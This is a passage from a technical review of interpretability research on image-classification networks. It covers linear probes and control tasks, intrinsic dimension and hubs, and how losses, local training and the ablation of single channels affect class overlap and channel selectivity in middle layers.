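The probes in this table were trained on only ten images per class, while those in the thesis were trained on 250. Malashin and colleagues also trained probes on ResNet-18 with the full training set, using small, medium and large pooling windows. These probes were considerably more accurate but led to the same conclusions, so the number of images probably doesn't explain the disagreement on its own. Depth could be another reason, since layer 124 of ResNet-152 comes after 30 blocks of stage 3, whereas ResNet-18 has only two blocks in that stage. Even in the less favourable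 results, a linear classifier can sort most images into the right broad group from the middle layers.

The two columns differ because a probe trained on 1000 classes is more flexible than one trained on three groups. Its boundary between any two classes is flat, but its boundary between all the animals and all the artefacts consists of many flat pieces. In the XOR example, a linear probe trained on the four blobs as separate classes identifies each of them, and merging its predictions in pairs solves the task that a two-class probe could not. How well a linear probe can decode a group from a layer therefore depends on which labels the probe is trained on.

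Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. According to Spiridonov and colleagues, some want a minimal probe, so that any success must come from the layer, while others want the most powerful probe available, because a weak one underestimates the information in the layer. A linear probe is by definition the right choice for testing when classes become linearly separable, but it can't determine whether a layer contains class information at all.

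### Control tasks

A powerful probe can score well because it has learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on representations from ELMo, a language model, to identify each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can predict these tags only by recognising the word and memorising its tag.

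| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probe with a hidden layer was hardly better at the real task but much better at memorising. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the memorising task (not to be confused with the class selectivity of a channel). Ranking layers by selectivity can give a different order from ranking them by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but less selective, 26.0 against 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer, which would help a probe that memorises.

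*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike natural language, because the best model for it memorises the vocabulary. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag.

Control tasks don't carry over directly to images, because photographs don't recur the way words do. If the labels are shuffled among the images, any probe will perform at chance on new images, however much it has memorised. A closer equivalent is to assign whole classes to groups at random and have the probe predict the group. Malashin and colleagues used random groups to assess the final output of their networks. ResNet-18's output fell in the correct group for 96.3% of images when the groups were real, and for 83% when they were random groups of the same sizes. The same comparison in the middle layers would show how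 much of a probe's success at separating animals from artefacts comes from real similarity within each group, and how much from identifying the individual classes.

### Untrained networks and training without labels

Even random layers can make classes easier to read. Alain and Bengio probed a small, untrained convolutional network on MNIST and found that the probe's error fell from 8% to 2% through the random layers, with the biggest improvement at the first rectified linear step. This is plausible given the XOR example, where two rectified units were enough to separate the classes. A random layer with many units gives the probe many such nonlinear combinations, some of which happen to be useful.

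On ImageNet, random layers help much less. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* compares probes for the 1000 classes on the five convolutional layers of AlexNet, with three kinds of weights:

| Layer | Trained with labels | Trained without labels | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 12.9% | 11.6% |
| 2 | 36.3% | 29.2% | 17.1% |
| 3 | 44.2% | 38.2% | 16.9% |
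| 4 | 48.3% | 39.8% | 16.3% |
| 5 | 50.5% | 36.1% | 14.1% |

Accuracy peaked at layer 2 and then declined in the network with random weights, but kept rising through layer 5 in the network trained on labels. The gap between them grew from 8 percentage points at layer 1 to 36 at layer 5, so the architecture alone explains little of the increase with depth. The trained network reached 44% at layer 3 and 48% at layer 4, even though the thesis found only one density peak in most of AlexNet's convolutional layers.

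The middle column shows results for a network trained without class labels. Its training alternates between grouping the network's own features into clusters and training the network to predict those clusters. A probe on this network was only 6 points less accurate than one on the network trained with labels in layer 3, but 14 points less accurate in layer 5. A middle layer can therefore make ImageNet's classes fairly easy to read without being trained to distinguish them, which is a reason not to treat high probe accuracy there as proof of class-specific features.

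How much training improves probe accuracy depends on the architecture and the task. *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026) tested a ResNet and PointNet, a network for sets of points, on data from nuclear physics experiments. Even with random weights, probes on both networks did much better than a naive classifier. Training helped the ResNet more than PointNet. In one of the two tasks, probes with curved boundaries did noticeably better than linear ones, especially after training. Training can therefore produce class structure that a linear probe misses, as in the XOR example, though the study probed whole networks rather than their middle layers.

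### The best layer for probing and for clustering

In ResNet-152, probes and clusters improve at different depths. They can also peak at different layers. In *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) trained networks on broad classes that each combined several ImageNet classes. One data set had 13 broad classes of four ImageNet classes each, and the networks were trained using only the 13 labels. The researchers then searched for clusters within each broad class and checked whether these matched the four hidden classes. They also trained linear probes to predict the hidden classes from the same layers.

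In a ResNet-50, probe accuracy rose with depth almost without interruption. Clustering scores also generally rose, but they fluctuated more, even between layers of the same stage. In a VGG-16, clusters matched the hidden classes best at the first of the three fully connected layers and less well after it. Adding batch normalisation moved the best layer further forward without raising its score. Nguyen and Kornblith conclude that the layers with the highest probe accuracy don't necessarily give the best clusters.

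This test differs from the purity measurements on ResNet-152 because training did not encourage the network to separate the hidden classes, and to some extent encouraged it to merge them. The result depended strongly on how similar the hidden classes were. When Nguyen and Kornblith assigned the ImageNet classes to the 13 groups at random, so that each group contained unrelated classes, the hidden classes formed much clearer clusters. They suggest that a network can recognise a natural group by features its members share, but has to learn separate features for the members of a random group.

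Three VGG-16 networks trained from different random starting weights had very similar scores for class mixing in every layer. But they grouped different images together, and the ARI between their clusterings was low in most layers.

### Probing inside a block

Most of these studies treat a block as the smallest unit of depth. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, used nearly 90,000 probes on 18 data sets to look inside the blocks of 15 vision transformers. They point out that Alain and Bengio found their steady rise in convolutional networks trained with labels for a single task, whereas some studies of transformers found the best features in the last layer and others in the middle.

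Researchers usually probe the output of a whole transformer block rather than the steps inside it, but that output gave the highest accuracy in only 5.9% of the 270 combinations of network and data set. In 64.8%, accuracy was highest at the nonlinear activation inside the block's feedforward part, usually in the second half of the network. Choosing the best step within the last block tended to improve accuracy more than choosing the best block and probing its output. Part of this advantage may come from the size of the probe, since the feedforward activation generally has more values than the block's output. These probes also predicted the labels of other data sets, so they partly measure how well features transfer.

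A ResNet's blocks also contain different kinds of layers, although Odonnat and colleagues did not test convolutional networks. At every depth of ResNet-50, Spiridonov and colleagues could recover almost all of the input to the 1 × 1 convolutions that increase the number of channels. For those that reduce the number, the recoverable share started at 84% and fell in deeper blocks. Alain and Bengio probed only the sum at the end of each ResNet-50 block, so their smooth curve could hide differences between layers within a block.

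## Why middle layers mix the classes

Linear probes can identify classes in middle layers whose clusters still overlap, so the overlap can't simply mean that class information is missing. Researchers have proposed several other causes: objects appear in different positions, images of one class vary in many ways, distances behave oddly in high-dimensional spaces, classes share features, and the training loss acts directly only on the output. More than one can be true, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

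### Objects in different positions

The distance between two flattened vectors is computed position by position, so a cat can be as far from a shifted copy of itself as from a truck. Suppose the cat produces activations whose squares add up to E, and the rest of the photograph produces none. If the cat moves far enough that the same activations appear at entirely different positions, the squared distance between the flattened vectors is E + E = 2E. The squared distance to a truck that excites entirely different channels equally strongly is also 2E.

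*Inference Graphs for CNN Interpretation* shows how much activations differ from one position to another. The study grouped the activations at individual positions in a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 into clusters, using one number per channel for each position, and measured the distances between the cluster centres. In a fully connected network, where each cluster contained whole images, clusters dominated by the same class drew closer together from the third layer onward. In ResNet-20, the clusters stayed "local and diverse" even in the top layers, where receptive fields cover the entire image, and the most common class made up a relatively small share of each cluster.

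The class therefore depends on which clusters occur together in an image. For "pineapple", the most influential clusters in the last part of a VGG-16 showed grassy tops, the body of the fruit, and rough textures with a round edge. When two pineapples lie in different places, comparing their flattened vectors may match the top of one with the body of the other. Classification hardly depended on position. A linear classifier given only the number of times each cluster from the last layer of ResNet-20 occurred in an image had an error close to the network's own 8.8%.

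Pooling should remove most of the overlap if position is the main cause. In Jia and colleagues' bird experiment, max pooling made nearest-neighbour predictions from ResNet-50's last stage much more accurate. But with the same pooling, predictions from the end of stage 3 were still wrong for almost two thirds of the birds, so the classes must also mix there for other reasons.

### Variation unrelated to class

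Two photographs of a Samoyed can differ in lighting, pose and background. As in the example with 1,000 noise coordinates, enough variation of this kind can keep the class from showing up in distance-based scores.

Middle layers retain a lot of information unrelated to class. In *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021) trained decoders to reconstruct the image from each layer of a ResNet-32 for CIFAR-10, and additional convolutional networks to predict the class from each layer. By these estimates, information about the image decreased gradually with depth while information about the class stayed the same, so a middle layer contains as much information about the class as a late layer, mixed with more information about other aspects of the image.

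Some irrelevant variation, such as brightness, cannot explain overlap in the middle layers, because the split into light and dark images disappears within the first 34 layers of ResNet-152, more than a hundred layers before the classes form clusters. Pose and background are more plausible explanations. In Majhi's ResNets, augmentation, which trains a network to ignore framing and left-right orientation, reduced overlap for far fewer class pairs in stage 2 than in the last stage. Such variation may therefore persist through the middle layers even when training discourages it.

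None of these studies included a more direct test, which would use images of objects in the same pose, with the same lighting and background. If the classes overlapped just as much in the middle layers, this explanation would be wrong.

### High dimension and hubs

The activation vectors of a layer may have hundreds of thousands of numbers but vary in far fewer independent ways. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of coordinates that can describe them without much loss. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, estimated it from the distances r₁ and r₂ to each image's nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the density of images is roughly constant over such short distances, the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ has the probability density

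f(μ) = d · μ^−(d+1), for μ ≥ 1

where d is the intrinsic dimension. The d that makes the ratios of N images most likely is

d = N / Σ_i log μ_i

For half of the images in a d-dimensional representation, the second-nearest neighbour should be less than 2^(1/d) times as far away as the nearest. That factor is 1.07 for ten dimensions and 1.007 for a hundred, so in a hundred dimensions the second neighbour is typically less than 1% farther away. Small differences unrelated to class can then determine which images count as neighbours.

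Ansuini and colleagues estimated the dimension of each of seven image categories separately in 14 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, using 500 images per category. In the VGG networks and ResNets, the estimate rose to between 100 and 120 at 20 to 40% of the way through the network, then fell to around ten at the output. The estimate was nearly flat across the layers of an untrained VGG-16, so training raised it in the middle layers and lowered it in the last ones.

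High dimension also produces hubs, such as the images that appear in thousands of neighbourhoods in ResNet-152. If images lie on a sphere of radius R in many dimensions, any two of them are about √2 · R apart, because their directions from the centre are almost perpendicular. But an image at the centre is only R away from all of them, which makes it everyone's nearest neighbour. Doimo and colleagues describe this arrangement at layer 34 of that network, where the estimated dimension peaks and the largest hub is a neighbour of most other images. To test their impression that hubs are simple pictures, they computed the entropy of each image's pixel values:

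S = −Σ_v p_v log₂ p_v

Here p_v is the share of pixels with value v, and the result is averaged over the three colours. An image of a single colour has entropy 0. The average entropy of an image's neighbours was lowest around layer 34, which supports the impression.

However, the largest hubs can't account for most of the overlap. With 30 neighbours per image, the neighbour lists have 2.7 million places in total. The largest hub fills 2.8% of them, so the ten largest can fill at most 28%. Purity in this layer is near 0, so most of the remaining places must also go to images of the wrong class. Smaller hubs may fill many of these.

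Another problem with this explanation is that the estimated dimension peaks in the first half of the network and then declines, but purity in ResNet-152 is still only 0.10 at layer 142 of 153. High dimension could explain the overlap around the peak better than the overlap at the end of the middle layers.

#### Does the dimension really rise?

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, prove that the true dimension can't rise from layer to layer. Their argument applies to any function f that stretches distances by at most a constant factor L:

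‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

Convolutions, rectified linear units, pooling, batch normalisation and shortcuts can bend or flatten a surface, but they can't give it more dimensions. The proof of this also holds if each class lies on a separate surface. Yet in a ResNet-34, the estimated dimension of single ImageNet classes increased with depth, so the estimates can't be tracking the true dimension.

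The estimates closely followed how evenly the variance is spread over directions. Schulte and Rügamer studied this mainly in language models, but found a similar pattern in convolutional networks.

An experiment by Ansuini and colleagues fits this interpretation. They brightened each MNIST image by a random amount, adding the same value to every pixel. This stretched the data along one direction, and the estimated dimension of the input fell from about 13 to 3, although the images now varied in one more way. A small convolutional network trained on these images still reached about 98% accuracy. The estimate rose in its first layers before falling, unlike with ordinary MNIST. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) explains such a rise in the same way. If one coordinate is multiplied by a large factor, the measured dimension drops to one, and a network that shrinks this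 coordinate seems to add dimensions. On the paper's artificial data, the estimate fell steadily with depth.

The correction changes the explanation of overlap less than one might expect, because distances become nearly equal whenever variance is spread evenly over many directions, whatever the true dimension is. But most of these directions presumably have little to do with class, which makes this explanation hard to distinguish from the previous one. High dimension may just reflect the irrelevant variation left after the network removes the few features, such as brightness, that dominate the pixels.

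### Features that classes share

Classes may also mix because their images activate the same channels. Dog breeds share fur, snouts and four legs, so a layer that detects these features will place many breeds close together.

*Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* looked for such features in GoogLeNet by averaging each channel's response to every ImageNet class. To find the channels most relevant to a group of classes, the study divided the lower quartile of each channel's responses to the group by the upper quartile of its responses to all other images. A ratio above 1 means that at least three quarters of the group's images excite the channel more strongly than three quarters of the other images do.

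In an early layer, no channel responded specifically to wheeled vehicles, and even the most relevant channels could separate only broader groups. In an intermediate layer, some channels distinguished wheeled vehicles from other classes. The four channels most relevant to strawberries in that layer responded to red objects, dotted objects, objects with bumps, and natural objects with a triangular shape. Each of these features also occurs in other classes, so a strawberry is identified by their combination.

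If shared features cause the overlap, similar classes should stay mixed the longest. They do in ResNet-152, where animals and artefacts form separate groups before individual classes emerge. Trained networks also tend to confuse similar classes. When the 2017 study sorted ImageNet's classes by similarity, more than 98% of misclassifications were between two natural objects or between two artefacts. Nguyen and Kornblith's experiment supports this explanation too, since hidden classes formed clearer clusters when the researchers had grouped unrelated classes together.

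But similarity between related classes can't explain all of the overlap. Animals and artefacts also mixed at layer 142 of ResNet-152, where roughly a quarter of the images were in the wrong one of the two broad clusters. Some of this mixing may come from features that very different classes share. In GoogLeNet, some channels that detected the pose of vehicles also responded strongly to mammals. The same activations can help to recognize a broad group and make it harder to separate the classes within it, so whether we call pose a shared feature or irrelevant variation is partly a matter of wording.

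### A loss that acts only on the output

Cross-entropy directly rewards class separation only in the last layer. This explains why classes can still overlap in the middle layers after training, but not what causes the overlap. Majhi's network with random labels is an extreme example because it separated the groups only in its last stage.

If the loss allows overlap but doesn't require it, changing the loss should change the overlap, possibly without much effect on accuracy. Researchers have tried changing the loss both to increase overlap and to reduce it.

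#### Rewarding a network for mixing classes

Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, measured how thoroughly classes mix during training and then trained networks to mix them more. Their score for a batch of b images is

loss = −(1/b) Σ_i log [ Σ_j exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / T) / Σ_k exp(−‖x_i − x_k‖² / T) ]

The upper sum covers the other images of image i's class, and the lower sum covers all other images. If we pick a neighbour for image i at random, favouring closer images, the fraction is the probability that the neighbour belongs to the same class. With ten equally sized and thoroughly mixed classes, this probability is about 0.1 and the loss is about 2.3. If every image has only images of its own class nearby, the loss is close to 0. The temperature T determines how much distant images count, and Frosst and colleagues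 used the value that gave the lowest loss.

Frosst and colleagues measured how mixed the classes were in each layer of the last block of a ResNet during training on CIFAR-10. Mixing dropped sharply at first, then rose in every layer except the final one, where it kept falling. Averaged over whole blocks, mixing stayed constant or rose in the first three and fell in the last. They suggest that the lower layers were learning features shared by several classes, though these measurements alone can't confirm this. On MNIST, mixing decreased in all layers, probably because the digits are already easy to separate in the pixels.

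They then added the score to the training objective with a negative weight, so that the network was rewarded for mixing classes in its hidden layers while still having to separate them at the output:

| Data set | Runs averaged | Accuracy with ordinary training | Accuracy with a reward for mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 98.82% | 99.16% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 90.25% | 91.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 89.71% | 89.90% |

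(The paper also lists averages for SVHN, but they repeat the CIFAR-10 figures and are higher than the best SVHN runs, so they are probably a misprint. The best run improved from 87.63% to 88.81%.)

On CIFAR-10, the gain is 19 more correct classifications out of 10,000 test images, or 0.19 percentage points. It may well be real, since it is an average over many runs. The paper doesn't state how much single runs varied, but if they varied by about 0.3 points, the difference between two averages of 100 runs would be uncertain by only about 0.04 points. On MNIST, errors fall by more than a quarter, but this result comes from four runs. A search over weights for the mixing term also settled on strongly negative values, which favour mixing, although it seems to have used test accuracy to choose them.

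Even if the gains are real, they are weak evidence that mixing itself improves classification. The networks had no other protection against overfitting, such as dropout, and on SVHN the reward delayed overfitting by about 5,000 training steps. Many other constraints might have done the same. Also, in Majhi's experiments, augmentation raised accuracy while reducing overlap. The results do show that a network can classify at least as well when its hidden layers mix the classes more than they normally would.

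Frosst and colleagues also found that networks trained to mix classes were better at detecting images unlike their training data. For example, one such network trained on SVHN's house numbers placed CIFAR-10 photographs in a separate cluster from the digits.

#### Training each layer to separate classes

The opposite experiment is to make the early layers separate the classes themselves. In *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet*, Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon (2018) trained a convolutional network one layer at a time. They trained each new layer together with a temporary classifier to predict the class, then froze the layer, discarded the classifier and added the next layer. With linear temporary classifiers, the network outperformed AlexNet on ImageNet. With temporary classifiers that had one or two hidden layers of their own, a VGG-11 trained this way was as accurate as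 one trained in the ordinary way.

Wang and colleagues found a much higher cost on CIFAR-10. They divided a ResNet-32 into modules of equal depth and trained each to predict the class, without letting any error signal pass from one module to an earlier one. Ordinary training gave a test error of 7.37%. These are the errors with separate modules:

| Number of modules | Linear classifier on each module | Small network on each module | Small network and image reconstruction |
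|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.30% | 8.69% | 8.13% |
| 4 | 16.07% | 11.48% | 8.64% |
| 8 | 21.19% | 14.17% | 11.40% |
| 16 | 24.59% | 16.21% | 14.23% |

With linear classifiers, the classes were far easier to separate after the first modules than after the same layers of an ordinary network. But later modules added little, and the ordinary network eventually did better. Wang and colleagues estimate that the early modules had lost some of the information about the class. A short module can't use every relevant detail, so it discards some that later modules would need and can't recover.

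A remedy called InfoPro also trains each module to preserve enough information to reconstruct the image. With 16 modules, the largest improvement came from replacing the linear classifier with a small network, which doesn't force the classes to be linearly separable so early. This reduced the error from 24.59% to 16.21%. Training the modules to preserve information reduced it to 14.23%, and a different classification loss reduced it to 12.75%. On ImageNet, a ResNet-152 with two InfoPro modules had an error of 21.45%, slightly below the 21.60% of ordinary training.

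Wang and colleagues believe that the local training method of Nøkland and Eidnes (2019) loses information in the same way, because it also mostly optimises each part of the network for its own short-term performance. They did not include this method in their comparison.

Early separation does not always reduce accuracy. The 2017 study of class hierarchies added extra outputs to AlexNet's convolutional layers and trained them to predict broad groups, three at the first layer and more at later ones. The error signal from the main output still reached every layer. The share of images whose correct class was not among the network's top five guesses fell from 19.6% to 13.0%. That is a far larger gain than Frosst and colleagues achieved by rewarding overlap, although it comes from a single retrained network.

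Separating classes early therefore seems harmful mainly when it destroys information that later layers need. These results make it unlikely that a network must mix its classes in its middle layers to classify well. But the experiments measured accuracy and linear separability, not cluster overlap, so we don't know how tightly the classes clustered in the locally trained layers.

#### Classes that separate and then mix again

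The rise in mixing that Frosst and colleagues observed has a parallel in much smaller networks. Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues (2024), in *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalization*, trained a fully connected network with 20 hidden units to distinguish odd from even digits, using 8,192 MNIST images. They scaled the activation vectors to length 1 and tracked the distance between the centres of the two classes, along with each class's radius R:

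R² = (1 / 2n²) Σ ‖x − y‖², summed over all pairs of the class's n images

For the first 12 to 15 epochs, the classes shrank and moved apart. Then they slowly expanded and moved closer together again, though they remained better separated than before training.

The cause was a small group of about 800 difficult images that were still misclassified at the turning point, which Ciceri and colleagues call stragglers. When they removed the stragglers and trained the network again, the classes no longer expanded. Removing the same number of random images did not prevent the expansion. The network apparently gives up some of the separation between most images to classify the last difficult ones correctly. About 85% of the stragglers were the same in two networks with different starting weights, compared with 9% expected by chance, so which images become stragglers depends mostly on the data. The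 expansion disappeared when the network was trained on random labels.

This explanation for why classes mix again doesn't require the network to discover general features. But it may not apply to the middle layers of large convolutional networks. Ciceri and colleagues measured only the first hidden layer, even in deeper networks, and report that layers near the output behave differently. In the ResNet studied by Frosst and colleagues, classes also separated quickly and then mixed slowly, but nobody has checked whether stragglers caused this. Not all convolutional networks clearly follow this order. In Majhi's ResNet-20 networks, about three quarters of the significant changes in overlap during training were decreases.

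## Whether single channels are specific to a class

The overlap of class clusters depends on how all the channels in a layer respond together, so a layer with thoroughly mixed clusters could still contain a channel that responds only to tennis balls. Pictures of what activates single channels suggest that channels like this exist, but they usually show only the strongest responses. Later researchers measured how channels respond to every class, removed channels to see which classes the network then classified less accurately, and trained networks to have fewer class-selective channels.

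### Two scores for a single channel

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, average a channel's activation over all positions and then over the images of each class. Their selectivity index is

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the highest class mean and μ_rest is the mean over all other classes. The index is 0 if the channel's average response is the same for every class and 1 if it responds to only one. A channel that averages 3 for one class and 1 for the rest scores 0.5.

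A channel can have a high index without responding to only one class. Suppose a channel responds equally to all 118 dog breeds in ImageNet and to nothing else. For any one breed, the average response to the other 999 classes is 117/999, or 0.12, of the response to that breed, so the index is 0.79 even though the channel doesn't distinguish between breeds. The index also depends on the number of classes. On CIFAR-10, a channel that responded equally to half of the ten classes and to nothing else would have an index of only 0.38.

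A low index can be misleading too, because a channel with a little information about many classes scores low. When Morcos and colleagues added batch normalization to networks for CIFAR-10, the channels became much less selective, but the mutual information between channels and classes increased.

Average precision is a stricter score. To compute it, we rank all images by how strongly the channel responds to them. For each image of the class, we calculate the share of images ranked at or above it that belong to the class, then average these shares. The result is 1 if every image of the class ranks above all other images. The dog channel would score only about 0.01 for a single breed, because that breed's images are scattered among those of 117 other breeds.

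### Selective channels and overlapping clusters

Two artificial examples show how little the selectivity of single channels reveals about clusters. Both use pooled vectors with 512 channels.

In the first, one channel always averages 1 for class A and 0 for class B, so its index is 1. The other 511 channels vary with a variance of 1, regardless of class. Like the 1,000 noise coordinates in the example about linear probes, they drown out the class difference in the distances, so the clusters overlap almost completely. (The index ignores scale. If the selective channel averaged 30 instead of 1, its index would still be 1, but the clusters would be far apart.)

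In the second example, every channel averages 1.1 for one class and 0.9 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Half of the channels respond more to class A and half to class B. A classifier using a single channel would misclassify 31% of the images, but the small differences add up over 512 channels.

| | One selective channel | 512 weakly selective channels |
|---|---|---|
| Highest selectivity index | 1 | 0.1 |
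| Average squared distance within a class | 1,022 | 41 |
| Average squared distance between classes | 1,023 | 61 |
| Clusters | Overlap | Separate |

### Channels as class detectors

In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik looked for "grandmother cells" in AlexNet. The name comes from the idea that a brain cell might respond only to one's grandmother. A grandmother cell for cats would respond strongly to all cats and to nothing else, so it would have a high average precision.

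One study tested the 256 filters of the fifth and last convolutional layer of a network trained on ImageNet. It used images of objects from PASCAL VOC, a data set with 20 classes, cropped to their bounding boxes. For each object, it recorded only the strongest response of each filter.

Only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats, had a filter that came close to being a detector for that class. For most other classes, even the best filters responded to many objects of the wrong class before they responded to a modest share of the right ones.

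To find out how many filters the other classes needed, the researchers trained a linear classifier for each class and ranked the filters by the size of their weights. They then trained new classifiers using only the top filters:

| Class | Filters for 50% of full performance | Filters for 90% of full performance |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Car | 3 | 30 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 35 |
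| Horse | 10 | 45 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |

The median class needed 40 filters for 90% of the performance. Even people, the class with the best single detector, needed 15.

Sets of filters were more class-specific than individual filters. Agrawal and colleagues compared the 50 most useful filters for each class and found little overlap between classes, though related classes shared more. Two random sets of 50 would share about ten filters.

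These results come from the end of AlexNet's convolutional layers. Single-class detectors are probably even rarer in its middle layers, since selectivity increased from the first layer to the seventh. Morcos and colleagues also found that selectivity rose with depth, in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and in a smaller network for CIFAR-10.

### Testing every channel against every class

Garcia-Gasulla, Parés and colleagues (2017), in *On the Behavior of Convolutional Nets for Feature Extraction*, used a more lenient test and found class information almost everywhere. They took a VGG16 trained on ImageNet and examined all 12,416 of its features: 4,224 channels from the 13 convolutional layers, averaged over positions, and 8,192 units from two fully connected layers. They compared each feature's activations for one class with its activations for the rest of the data set, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov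 distance:

D = ± max over x of |F_class(x) − F_rest(x)|

Here F_class(x) is the share of the class's images with an activation of at most x, and F_rest(x) is the same share for all other images. The sign is positive if the class tends to have higher activations and negative if it tends to have lower ones. A value of 1 or −1 means the two sets of activations don't overlap.

The researchers did this for every class in 11 data sets, including ImageNet's validation images, bird species, flowers, food and indoor scenes. Every layer had features that distinguished each class from the rest. In the convolutional layers, low activations were about as informative as high ones.

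Very few values of D were close to 0, but this could be partly due to chance. With 50 images per class, as in the ImageNet test, D would average about 0.12 in size even for random labels. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with shuffled labels. In most shuffled classes, no feature had a D above a limit somewhere between 0.1 and 0.3. Every real class had some features with a D of up to about 0.4, and a few classes had some up to 0.9. After they discarded values that were probably noise, more than half of the features remained informative for an average class.

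A feature can be strongly selective for a class without being specific to it. In VGG19, a middle-layer channel that responded to colourful patterns had a D of 0.86 for florists' shops when they were compared with 66 other kinds of indoor scene. A channel in the first block, where filters detect edges and gradients, had a D of 0.87 for one species of flower, the alpine sea holly. Among photographs of vehicles or dogs, the same channels would probably be selective for different classes or none. Selectivity depends partly on which other classes are in the data set.

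### Removing channels

A selective channel may still contribute little to the network's answer. Researchers test this by ablating the channel (setting its output to zero) and classifying the images again.

Morcos and colleagues ablated channels one at a time in an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 and in a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, and measured how much the loss on test images increased. Removing channels that were selective for a class did no more damage than removing unselective ones. In the CIFAR-10 network it did less, with a rank correlation of −0.428 between selectivity and damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later ones showed no relationship. They concluded that studying highly selective channels could be a misleading way to understand a network.

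Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed that removing one channel hardly affects overall accuracy, but they also measured accuracy for each class. They used AlexNet and ResNet18, trained either on ImageNet or on Places, a data set with 365 kinds of scene. One channel in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a channel for waterfalls lowered accuracy by 50 points for waterfalls and also reduced it for fountains and hot springs.

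These results fit together because overall accuracy is an average over classes. If one of 365 equally common classes loses 50 points and the others stay the same, overall accuracy falls by 50/365, or 0.14 points. By this measure, a channel that helps every class by half a point would seem more than three times as important. Measuring overall damage therefore favours channels that serve many classes, and a channel that serves only one can never score high. This explanation works less well for CIFAR-10, where a loss of 50 points in one class would lower overall accuracy by 5 points.

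In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places, removing a single channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points for more than half of the channels. With 365 classes, the largest loss would be fairly big even if the losses were random, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, each a mixture of all the channels. This lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class by less. Removing selective channels tended to cause the largest losses for a single class, the opposite of the pattern for overall accuracy.

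To test how classes depend on groups of channels, the researchers removed channels from this layer one at a time for each class, always choosing the one whose removal most reduced that class's accuracy. Accuracy for the class fell by about 28 points after five channels and by more than 40 after ten. Removing randomly chosen channels made almost no difference.

Predicting which class a channel will affect is harder. Given a channel's selectivity for each of the 365 classes, a simple classifier correctly predicted the worst-affected class for 38% of the channels in new networks, which is far better than guessing. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some units matter for most classes, others only for specific ones, and some for none.

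### Training for and against selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out another weakness of ablation. If several channels perform the same function, removing one has little effect even if the function is essential. Because the network learned with the channel in place, removing it also can't show whether the network needed to develop selective channels.

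They therefore changed the training objective to

loss = cross-entropy − α · (average selectivity index)

where the average covers all channels in the convolutional layers and gives each layer equal weight. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 networks for each setting. Penalising selectivity had the following effects:

| Network and data | Average selectivity | Accuracy |
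|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.22 | From 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No clear change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced about 2.5-fold | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced about 20-fold | About 2 points lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Reduced 5-fold | 0.5 points lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Reduced 10-fold | About 1 point lower |

Rewarding selectivity always reduced accuracy. With the strongest reward, accuracy in the ResNet18 fell to about 25%.

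The networks might have kept their selectivity but spread it over combinations of channels, where the penalty didn't apply. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the combination with the highest selectivity. In most layers, this maximum also fell as the penalty increased, so those layers had really become less selective. It hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, perhaps because class-selective combinations are difficult to avoid close to the output.

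A network can therefore classify well with almost no class-selective channels, so a low selectivity index in a middle layer is no evidence that the layer lacks class information. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) suggests that class selectivity in single units may even be a "red herring". This seems too strong for ordinary networks. They could have learned to recognize bedrooms without a channel for beds, but once they have such a channel, removing it makes them much worse at recognizing bedrooms.

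### What middle-layer channels respond to

If few middle-layer channels detect classes, the rest may detect something else. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared channels with almost 1,200 labelled concepts, such as colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. The images are labelled pixel by pixel, so the labels show exactly where a wheel or a patch of grass is.

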